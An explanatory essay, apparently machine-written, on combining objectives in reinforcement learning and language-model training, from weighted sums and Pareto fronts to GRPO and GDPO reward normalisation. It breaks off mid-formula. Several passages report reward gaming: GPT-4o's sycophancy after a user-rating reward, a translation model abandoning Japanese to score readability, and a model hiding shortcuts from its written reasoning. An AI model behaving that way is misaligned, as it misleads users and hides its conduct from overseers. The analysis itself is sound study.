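Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue for single scores in reinforcement learning, where a system receives a numerical reward after each step and learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can. They propose that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce every ability associated with intelligence. For example, AlphaZero learned the openings, tactics and endgames of Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. They add that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, so a general method for maximising reward would cover those cases too.

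"Reward is enough" makes a claim about abilities, and it doesn't show that one number can capture what people want. It suggests that even a reward for collecting round pebbles might lead a system to use tools, persuade people to help and set up a company. If almost any reward can produce intelligence, a system's intelligence is not evidence that its reward was good. Richard Sutton, one of the paper's co-authors, makes a separate claim about goals, the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward.

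The economist Jensen (2001) argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that nobody can maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour needs a single-valued objective. Managers told to serve shareholders, staff and customers, with no rule for trading them off, can justify almost any decision, such as closing a loss-making factory for the sake of shareholders or keeping it open for the sake of staff.

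Jensen is right that managers need a rule for such conflicts, but the rule needn't add the objectives together. Anyone could check whether the workshop manager had kept to the one-hour limit on delays and then picked the schedule with the lowest mean. Jensen could reply that this rule counts as one objective because it still ranks every schedule, but then the argument supports clear rules in general, not any particular number. A single number doesn't guarantee accountability, as Wells Fargo's sales targets showed. Jensen's claim that maximising market value also serves society assumes that there are no monopolies or costs to outsiders, and a metric can easily leave out those costs.

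### The case for keeping objectives apart

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied to Silver and colleagues that weighted sums can never select some good compromises, and that no single score can represent strict priorities. They also doubted that designers can set the weights correctly on the first attempt. People disagree about ethics, priorities change, and the engineers who build a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor the people responsible for its use. Those responsible need to see the available trade-offs before choosing.

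One proposal is a cycle of review and adjustment. The system first learns a set of policies, each suited to a different way of valuing the objectives. An overseer picks one policy, reviews the results, and then keeps it, picks another or adds a missing objective.

They also argue that animals have several drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose importance changes with circumstances. This argument is weaker, because a single score can change with circumstances too. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that the drives' changing weights can become part of the state that the score depends on, so food can be worth more to an animal when it is hungry.

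Supporters of single-objective and multi-objective methods each claim that theirs is more general. Vamplew and colleagues treat a single reward as a list of rewards with only one entry. But a system with a longer list still has to rank its options before it can act. A reader commenting on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, argued that if a function S turns a list of values V into a ranking, the system is maximising the single objective S(V). The reader still saw advantages in keeping the list, because people can inspect V and change S while the system runs. In a 2022 post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that their approach also ends in a single number, which the system calculates after learning about each objective separately. Much of the practical dispute is therefore about when to combine the objectives.

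### A single score need not be a weighted sum

The four schedules on the workshop's Pareto front show what a weighted sum can miss. Suppose the manager multiplies the worst lateness by a weight, adds the mean completion time, and picks the schedule with the lowest total.

| Order | Mean (hours) | Worst lateness (hours) | Mean + 0.5 × lateness | Mean + 0.25 × lateness² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5.33 | 5 | 7.83 | 11.58 |
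| A, C, B | 5.67 | 2 | **6.67** | 6.67 |
| C, A, B | 6.33 | 1 | 6.83 | **6.58** |
| C, B, A | 6.67 | 0 | **6.67** | 6.67 |

A weight below 1/9 selects A, B, C. A weight between 1/9 and 1/2 selects A, C, B, and any higher weight selects C, B, A. No weight selects C, A, B, the schedule the manager gets by ruling out delays of more than an hour. Squaring the lateness solves this, because the second hour of delay then adds three times as much to the penalty as the first. The result is still a single score, and it is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, since utility can be any function of the outcome. Vamplew and colleagues' first objection therefore applies to weighted sums, not to single scores in general.

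Their objection about strict priorities is correct but often matters little in practice. A manager who puts punctuality first and uses the mean only to break ties violates the continuity condition, but any weight above 0.5 leads to the same choice, C, B, A. *VSPO* (2026) proves that with finitely many options, a large enough weight always selects the strict-priority winner. If lateness can vary by ever smaller fractions of a second, no weight is certain to be large enough.

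Theory does favour a weighted sum in one setting, combining the preferences of different people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each member of a group maximises expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Each member's utility can still be a nonlinear function of outcomes. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one member's utility by ten doesn't change that member's choices, so we can't tell from choices alone how much each member should count.

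### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything a system observes and does. If these preferences meet the four conditions, a suitable reward always exists. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward can depend on the whole history, so a real system may not have enough memory to compute it.

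Engineers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference. If the same step *t* comes before two histories A and B, the difference in utility between them must change by a factor γ(*t*), from 0 to 1, that depends only on *t*:

u(*t*A) − u(*t*B) = γ(*t*) (u(A) − u(B)).

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

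A simple preference for variety fails the fifth. Suppose a viewer who has just seen a romance wants an action film next, and a viewer who has just seen an action film wants a romance. The equation then requires action to have the higher utility when a romance comes first, and romance to have the higher utility when an action film comes first. A reward that depends only on the current film cannot meet both requirements, but one that also depends on the previous film can.

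*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) contains a similar counterexample, along with efficient algorithms that either construct a Markov reward for a task or show that none exists. Several Markov rewards used side by side can express more than a single one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power requires breaking at least one of their conditions.

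Diminishing returns also require memory. If value is the square root of a running total, adding 1 is worth 1 when the total is zero but only about 0.05 when it is 100. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't express this curve. They also prove that such a reward can reproduce a ranking of policies on several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. Raising whichever objective is doing worst usually can't be written as a weighted sum, because the right next step depends on the totals so far. The restriction to weighted sums arises because the reward ignores past totals, and rationality doesn't require it. A system that tracks its running total can pursue more kinds of goals, such as Abel and Ho's example of keeping a total within a range.

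Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a Markov reward is enough for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

Some goals fail the original four conditions, and more memory doesn't help. Bowling and colleagues show this for limits that apply on average. Suppose a taxi can take a fast route that earns 10 and uses 2 units of energy, or a slow one that earns 4 and uses none. Its owner wants the highest average earnings with an average energy use of at most 1. The slow route is better because only it meets the limit. But if a coin toss mixes each route with the slow one, the preference reverses. Half fast and half slow meets the limit and earns 7 on average, while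 slow either way still earns 4. This reversal breaks independence.

Charging the taxi 3 for each unit of energy doesn't solve the problem. Both routes are then worth 4, so every mixture of them scores the same, including those that exceed the limit. If the limit applied to each trip, the owner could ban the fast route, so it helps to ask early whether a limit applies to every case or only on average.

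A preference for fairness between people can also violate independence. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and a doctor is indifferent between them but thinks tossing a coin is better than just picking one. The doctor could restore independence by counting a kidney received after a fair draw as a different outcome from one received through someone's choice. But if people can redefine the outcomes whenever a condition fails, the conditions no longer rule out much.

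*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that people can't compare. The hypothesis assumes completeness, which allows someone to be indifferent between two options but not unable to compare them. For example, a judge may be unable to choose between a just sentence and a merciful one. If the judge is indifferent, a slight improvement to the merciful sentence should be enough to make the judge choose it. If the judge still can't choose, completeness fails. A machine in this position could ask a person to decide, but only if it keeps justice and mercy separate.

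### A score may exist that nobody can write down

Even when the conditions hold, the theorems prove only that a score exists. Vamplew and colleagues point out that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't help anyone design a reward that would make a machine behave like one.

Measuring someone's utility exactly can take more questions than anyone could answer. Ten attributes with five levels each have 5¹⁰ (almost 9.8 million) combinations, and the taxi method needs a question for nearly every one. If each attribute adds to the total regardless of the others, 50 numbers are enough, one for each level of each attribute. A weighted sum needs only ten weights. This is a good practical reason to use weighted sums, but they assume that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. That may be false, since good brakes, for example, are worth more on a fast car.

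People may also not know what they prefer until they see the options. The workshop manager might say in advance that an hour of lateness matters twice as much as an hour of mean completion time. With that weight, the best order is C, B, A. After seeing the table, the manager may decide that cutting the mean by an hour is worth two more hours of lateness, and choose A, C, B. In a weighted sum, that choice implies a weight on lateness of at most 0.5, compared with the original 2.

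A score can be hard to learn from even after someone has written it down. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley discuss a system that must reach a threshold on one objective and maximise another. It may meet the threshold at noon and fall below it by evening, so it can't receive a correct score until the day ends. It then has to work out from that one number which of the day's actions mattered.

### Changing and explaining the trade-off

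Suppose a taxi can take route A, which uses 20 minutes and 3 units of energy, or route B, which uses 25 minutes and 2 units. If a unit of energy is worth 4 minutes, the totals are 32 minutes for A and 33 for B, so the taxi takes A. If energy becomes more expensive and a unit is worth 6 minutes, the totals are 38 and 37, so B is better. A system that stored time and energy use separately can switch immediately, but one that learned only the original totals has to learn again.

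A system can have this advantage and still use a single final score. X's feed keeps its predictions separate until the final sum, so its engineers can change the weights without retraining the model. Changing the weights is harder when a system chooses long sequences of actions, because the best policy under the new weights may be one it has never tried. Learning many policies in advance helps, but Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that this generally takes more computing power, especially with many objectives.

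Most methods for training language models on several objectives still reduce the rewards to one number, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). *LEMUR* (2026) warns that a single reward learned from people's comparisons can mix up distinct criteria. If people preferred a reply because it was both accurate and polite, the learned score doesn't show how much each quality contributed, and they are hard to reweight later. Retraining a large model for every new weighting of the objectives is often unrealistic. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) instead trains one generative model for each objective and combines them when producing an output.

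Separate values also make a decision easier to question. A passenger who learns that the taxi took five extra minutes to save one unit of energy can object that the saving wasn't worth the time, but a passenger who learns only that 37 is less than 38 has nothing to dispute. Even so, the separate values cover only what the system tracks, and they don't justify the weight it gives each objective.

### Whether several objectives make a system less extreme

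Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, uses up all available resources. Smith and colleagues argue that when a system has several objectives, each one limits how the others can be pursued. For example, an objective of human autonomy would count against making people happy by confining them in a comfortable cage.

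Whether one score can stand for several objectives depends on how it combines them. Suppose a robot has ten hours on a beach, and each hour is worth 3 if it collects pebbles and 2 if it tidies up. The highest total comes from spending all ten hours on pebbles. If returns diminish, so that *x* hours of collecting and 10 − *x* hours of tidying are worth 3√*x* + 2√(10 − *x*), the best split is about 6.9 hours of collecting and 3.1 of tidying. Requiring at least four hours of tidying would also prevent the extreme result. Diminishing returns help only if the score also rewards another activity, since a robot scored only on pebbles would still collect them for all ten hours.

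None of this helps seabirds that nest on the beach if both jobs disturb them, because the robot works all ten hours however it splits its time between the jobs. An extra objective protects only what it covers. Twitter's ten engagement terms had the same weakness.

Smith and colleagues suggest giving losses more weight than equal gains. One function that does this scores a change of *z* as 1 − e^(−*z*). A gain of 1 then adds 0.63 and a loss of 2 subtracts 6.39, so one loss of 2 outweighs nine gains of 1. This can stop a system from sacrificing one objective for small improvements in all the others.

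It also makes the units important. Measuring an objective in grams instead of kilograms makes every change in it a thousand times larger, so that objective can dominate the rest. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also expect that a cautious system with many objectives might never act, though they suggest that when it is stuck could be a good time to ask a person. They aren't sure that adding objectives makes behaviour easier to predict, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

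The experimental evidence is limited. In a toy problem about breakable bottles, Smith and colleagues found that a flexible trade-off solved the task faster than a rule that first met a safety threshold. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that in some problems about avoiding side effects, single-objective systems were much harder to tune for safety. These results suggest that separate objectives can make tuning easier, but not that they would make a powerful system safe.

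### When one score is enough

With only four schedules to choose from, the workshop manager can look at the table and doesn't need a score. A system that makes thousands of choices does need a rule, and a single score is usually enough if it meets these conditions:

- The people affected accept its trade-offs after seeing the options it ranks highest, as well as in the abstract.
- The trade-offs hold over the whole range the system can reach. If they don't, the score needs a curve instead of a fixed weight.
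- Any limit that people refuse to trade away is outside the score, as a separate rule.
- The weights will stay acceptable for longer than it takes to retrain the system.
- Someone can notice a bad result and reverse it cheaply.

A delivery company that chooses routes by fuel and drivers' time may well meet all five conditions, because both cost money and a poor choice wastes only a few minutes. A company whose feed trades advertising revenue against community well-being will have trouble meeting the first condition, because people disagree about the exchange rate, and the last, because the damage may take months to appear. Both companies should record each objective separately before combining them, so that they can change the weights later and see which objective got worse when the score improved.

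## Combining several objectives in one system

Suppose a delivery company has one van for two villages. If the van spends the day in the east village, it delivers 10 parcels there and none in the west. A day in the west has the opposite result. If the van visits both, it loses time on the road and delivers only 4 parcels in each. Switching from any of these plans to another reduces deliveries to one village, so all three are on the Pareto front. The company's choice depends on how it combines the two delivery counts.

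| Plan | East | West | Average of the two | Lower of the two | Largest shortfall from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| West only | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Both villages | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

### Weighted sums, limits and priorities

The most common method is a weighted sum, like the one X uses to rank its feed. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the score of plan *x* on objective *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that objective's weight, the company picks the plan with the highest

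Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*).

If the east has weight *w* and the west 1 − *w*, the three plans score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the visit to both villages never wins, whatever the weights. If the van could deliver 6 parcels in each village on that visit, the plan would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

A weighted sum is easy to compute and explain, because the weights set how much of one objective is worth giving up for more of another. If all the weights are positive, the option with the best score is always on the Pareto front. The method suits cases where this trade-off stays the same however low one objective falls, such as the number of parcels one village receives.

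Another method, the workshop manager's, is to maximise one objective while requiring a minimum level of the other. In symbols, we maximise *f*₁(*x*) subject to *f*₂(*x*) ≥ *c*. If the west must get at least 3 parcels every day, the company can reject the east-only plan. It then chooses to visit both villages, because that delivers more in the east than the west-only plan does.

A system with too many plans to list can't cross them out one by one. Designers often turn the limit into a price instead, called a Lagrange multiplier (λ), and maximise

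*f*₁(*x*) + λ(*f*₂(*x*) − *c*).

The system raises λ when the west gets too little and lowers it when the west gets more than enough. For any fixed λ the formula is a weighted sum, so in this example the van visits only one village a day, the east when λ is below 1 and the west when it is above 1. λ settles around 1, and the van goes west on about 30% of days. The west gets its 3 parcels a day on average and the east gets 7, but the west gets nothing on the days the van goes east. Lagrange multipliers therefore suit limits on an average, such as a monthly energy budget, better than limits that must hold every time. The final value of λ also shows the trade-off, which here is one fewer parcel for the east for each extra parcel promised to the west.

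A strict priority order uses the second objective only to break ties on the first. If the east comes first, the van goes there every day, even if a fourth plan would deliver 9 parcels in each village. The company can avoid this by shortlisting the plans that score within 10% of the best for the east, then choosing the one with the best score for the west.

### Protecting whichever objective is doing worst

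The max–min rule picks the plan whose lowest score is highest:

max over *x* of minᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*).

The rule selects the visit to both villages, whose lower score is 4 instead of 0. It needs no weights, but the scores must be in comparable units. It uses only the lowest score, so it would select 4 parcels in each village over 3 in one and 100 in the other.

Chebyshev distance lets the company protect the weaker objective and still favour one village. It starts from an ideal point *z*, made up of the best score available on each objective separately, which is (10, 10) here. The company then minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

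maxᵢ *w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ(*x*)).

With equal weights, the visit to both villages wins because its largest shortfall is 6, compared with 10 for each of the others. It keeps winning while the east has between 37.5% and 62.5% of the total weight. Outside that range, the van goes only to the village with more weight. For any point on the Pareto front, some set of weights will select it, which isn't true of a weighted sum. The method can leave ties, so designers often add a small weighted sum to break them. For example, (4, 4) and (4, 9) tie when the first objective has the larger weighted shortfall in both.

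### Balance every time or on average

If the driver tosses a coin each morning to choose between the villages, each village gets 5 parcels a day on average, compared with 4 if the van visits both. Under the max–min rule, the coin toss is therefore better if the company compares average deliveries, but visiting both is better if it compares each day's deliveries, because the coin toss always leaves one village with nothing that day.

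If **r** is a day's results and *f* is the rule that combines them into a score, the choice is between *f*(E[**r**]), the score of the average results, and E[*f*(**r**)], the average of the daily scores. The two are equal when *f* is a weighted sum. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), *f*(E[**r**]) is appropriate when the same person uses a system many times and the results add up, and E[*f*(**r**)] is appropriate when each run serves a different person or there are only a few runs.

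If the parcels contain furniture, the villagers probably care about the total over a month, so the company should alternate between the villages. This gives each village the same average as the coin toss without relying on luck. If the parcels contain medicine that people need every day, the van should visit both villages each day. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that improves the chance of a cure but has side effects. Each patient cares about their own result rather than the average over other patients.

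### Offering a person several options

When nobody can agree on the weights in advance, a designer can produce several good options and let a person choose, as the workshop manager did with four schedules. A long Pareto front is hard to read, so the designer has to decide which points to show.

One way to combine several objectives is to maximise *hypervolume*. With two objectives, each option defines a rectangle with one corner at (0, 0) and the opposite corner at its scores. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. An option adds to it only if its rectangle covers area that the others don't.

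Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, used this to train several language models at once. For two models with scores (*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂), the area is

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ − min(*a*₁, *a*₂) × min(*b*₁, *b*₂).

Two identical models that score (0.6, 0.6) cover an area of 0.36. A pair that scores (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) covers 0.48, so training favours the varied pair even though every model's scores add up to 1.2. The result depends on where the rectangles start. The van's one-village plans cover no area when measured from (0, 0), but 11 each when measured from (−1, −1).

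Mukherjee and colleagues used their method, HaM, to train five models that shared most of their parameters. They compared it with training models on weighted sums of the objectives and with a method that puts the desired trade-off in the prompt. HaM had the best Pareto front in all three tests of harmlessness and humour, but in only one of three tests of harmlessness and helpfulness. The models were small, with at most 6.7 billion parameters, and were scored by reward models rather than people.

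Calculating the exact area also takes much more computation as models are added, because the formula has a term for every subset of the models: 31 terms for five models and more than a million for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest estimating the area from random sets of weights. They score each model by its worst weighted objective, a form of max–min.

An option on the Pareto front can still be unacceptable. In one of the paper's examples, a model at the helpful end of the range offered suggestions to a user who asked about ways to end their life. A designer should remove options that break a firm limit before anyone chooses among the rest.

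### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked with the French public employment service to test ways of combining two objectives. One score measured how well a vacancy matched what a job seeker had asked for, and the other predicted whether the person would be hired. The two scores usually ranked vacancies differently. On average, the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th on preferences, and the one that best matched a person's preferences ranked 4,403rd on hiring.

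Their theory values a vacancy by *p*, the chance that an application succeeds, multiplied by how much the person expects to gain from applying. Nobody can observe that gain directly, so they infer it from *p*ₐ, the chance that the person applies:

value = *p* × (−ln(1 − *p*ₐ)).

Suppose someone has a 40% chance of applying for one job, where 2% of applications succeed, and a 20% chance of applying for another, where 5% succeed. The formula gives these jobs values of 0.0102 and 0.0112, so the second should rank higher even though the person is half as likely to apply for it. Because the formula multiplies, it gives an attractive job that the person has no chance of getting a value of zero, whereas a weighted sum could still rank that job highly.

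In March 2022 the researchers invited 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. Each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five rules, assigned at random. Two rules used a single score. The other three kept the 25%, 50% or 75% of a pool of vacancies with the highest hiring scores, then ranked those by preference. The 50% version received the highest ratings. People clicked on about 4.8% of its vacancies, compared with 4.2% when the system ranked by preference alone. Only three people were hired through the recommendations, too few to compare the rules on hiring.

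A second experiment, in June 2023, had 30,973 participants and six rules. For one rule, the researchers gave the hiring model extra information about preferences and likely applications. People applied for the jobs this rule recommended about twice as often as for jobs recommended on preferences alone. A rule that only predicted applications did about as well on this measure. Combining the improved hiring model with the preference ranking roughly tripled the hiring rate, but from a base of only 0.42 per thousand, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The experiment compared five rules against the same baseline, so one such result could easily be luck.

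Bied and colleagues estimate that the improved hiring model came close to the best ranking their theory allows. But the theory assumes that job seekers know their chances of success, and it leaves out competition between them. If the service recommends one vacancy to thousands of people, each person's chance of getting the job falls. The experiments are stronger evidence that using both kinds of information attracts more interest than using preferences alone. They also suggest that the exact formula matters little when few people apply, because its result is then almost equal to *p* × *p*ₐ, the overall chance that a recommendation leads to a job.

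### Why equal weights don't mean equal influence

When scores are added together, one that varies widely has more influence on the total than one that barely changes. Suppose that, across answers, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point and readability has a standard deviation of 5. If the two are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. The sum then has a correlation of 0.98 with readability but only 0.20 with accuracy. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

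*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects language models trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

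Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained model to the original only 36% of the time. When they normalised each reward separately before adding them, that figure rose to 69%.

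Normalising rewards also removes any difference in scale that the designer intended, so the designer should apply weights afterwards. It can magnify noise in a reward that hardly varies.

Objectives on the same scale can still work against each other. A *gradient* is the direction in which to change a model's parameters to raise a score fastest. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) explain that objectives conflict when the angle between their gradients is more than 90 degrees. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 1). A small step along their sum, (2, 1), improves the first objective but makes the second worse.

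When the gradients of two objectives conflict, a method called PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. For example, it turns (3, 0) and (−1, 1) into (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (1.5, 2.5), a direction that improves both objectives. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing is left. No small change can then improve both objectives, so somebody has to choose between them.

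Dai and Xiao report that PCGrad improved a model that labels objects and estimates depth in indoor scenes. The model's labelling score rose by 2.3 percentage points and its depth error fell by 4 centimetres. They use this to argue that conflicting objectives help a model by stopping it from exploiting the quirks of any one metric. But PCGrad works by reducing conflict between objectives, so the result is better evidence that managing conflict helps than that conflict itself does.

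### Normalising each reward in language-model training

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fault in adding rewards before normalising them. An answer that meets two requirements may receive the same credit as one that meets only one. Suppose a model writes two answers, each of which can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2.

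GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

*A* = Σ *w*ₖ (*r*ₖ − mean(*r*ₖ)) / sd(*r*ₖ).

It then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the training signal larger. Before this rescaling, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those for 0 and 1.

GDPO doesn't recover every distinction between answers that GRPO loses. Suppose two of three answers are correct but badly formatted, and the third is well formatted but wrong. If the two normalised rewards have equal weights, they cancel exactly under Liu and colleagues' own formula, so GDPO gives no signal either. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO gives a useful signal and GRPO gives none.

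In tests of tool use, averaged over five runs, a small model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3% for GRPO. In mathematics, the models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives results on problems from AIME, a difficult competition.

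| Model | Measure | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Answers over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

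GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but none of the models became more accurate than before. GDPO shortened answers with less loss of accuracy than GRPO did. On four other sets of mathematics problems, GRPO was slightly more accurate in four of the twelve comparisons.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage for GDPO in coding models of four sizes. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's at three sizes, and 1.6 points higher at the largest. The benefit of separate normalisation therefore seems to depend on the task and its rewards.

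### When one reward is easier to earn

Changing the weights may have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn than another. For example, a model can shorten its answers more easily than it can solve harder problems. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5, the share of answers over the limit hardly changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. When the two rewards are simply added, a short wrong answer scores 1, the same as a long correct one. With the new condition, every wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer scores 1 and a short correct answer scores 2, so correctness takes strict priority over length. With GDPO and this condition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME, up from its original 55.4%, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit.

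The right balance can also change during training. *SAW* (2026) describes a run on tool use in which the correctness reward soon stopped varying between answers while the format reward kept changing. A reward that is the same for every answer gives the model nothing to learn from. When only a few answers still fail, normalising the reward can exaggerate those failures. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the remaining answer's format reward is 3.75 standard deviations below the mean. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO by adjusting each reward's weight according to how far the model has mastered it.

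### When an added reward does harm

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

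An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If user ratings have 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. This can happen even if the designer never meant to reward flattery and the ratings are useful in most other cases.

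OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The company said each change had looked beneficial individually. Its trials with users also looked good, but they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

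A misplaced penalty can also do harm. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may keep taking them without mentioning them.

### Who sets the weights, and when they should change

In the French experiments, the employment service set the weights used in the preference score. Occupation and skills each counted for about 33% of the score and pay for 6.6%. The weights were the same for everyone, even someone who would take any job that paid well. Bied and colleagues note that the service could instead estimate weights from people's applications. But applications reflect people's chances of success as well as their preferences, so the service would have to separate the two.

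Choosing which metrics to include also means choosing weights, since an omitted metric has a weight of zero. Dai and Xiao argue that competing metrics often reflect different groups' values, so dropping one can exclude the values of the people who care about it. Their main example is fairness, where a system can't satisfy some common definitions at once.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default, and tests it on 100 people from each of two groups. Fifty people default in the first group and 20 in the second. The model catches 80% of defaulters in both groups, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do default. It therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in the first group (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). The bank can't equalise all three rates unless the groups default equally often or the predictions are perfect. Someone has to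 decide which errors matter most, and the two groups may disagree.

Dai and Xiao recommend keeping the competing metrics and setting an acceptable range for each. They cite research on 18 datasets, which found that many models came close to satisfying several such metrics when small differences were allowed. People must then choose the ranges instead of a single metric, and they may disagree about those too.

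Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that priorities should also depend on the situation. They accept a single score when the objectives are measurable, comparable and stable, and when trading one for another is legitimate, as may be the case when writing code that must pass a set of tests. Otherwise, they want the system to work out which objectives apply, and which of those are firm limits, before it compares answers. For example, an assistant can safely give out a restaurant's address, but if someone asks for a private person's address, privacy should become a limit that helpfulness cannot outweigh. The system should also be able to ask a question, refuse or refer the request to a person.

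This avoids applying one set of weights to very different requests, but the system has to recognise the situation correctly. A stalker can claim to be an old friend, and a system that believes the claim may lift the limit when it is needed. A fixed limit will block some harmless requests, but a false story can't remove it. A designer can combine the two by letting the system tighten limits on its own while requiring a person to approve any exception.

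## Limiting how hard a system optimises

Every method of combining objectives needs a number for each one, but some objectives, such as community well-being, may never be reliably measurable. A designer can still reduce the harm by stopping the system before it pushes an incomplete metric to its maximum. The feed that started at (1, 1, 7, 7) did harm only after its proxy score passed 10, so a system that stopped at 10 would do as well as one with a complete metric.

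Reward models have a similar turning point, a case of extremal Goodhart. Wang, Tian and colleagues explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that strong optimisation pushes a language model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score may depend mostly on superficial features like an authoritative tone. Limiting optimisation keeps the language model to answers that the reward model can still score reliably.

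### Measuring how far a model has moved

To set a limit, developers need to measure how far optimisation has moved a model from where it started. They usually use *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the new one gives it with probability π(*y*), then

KL = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)),

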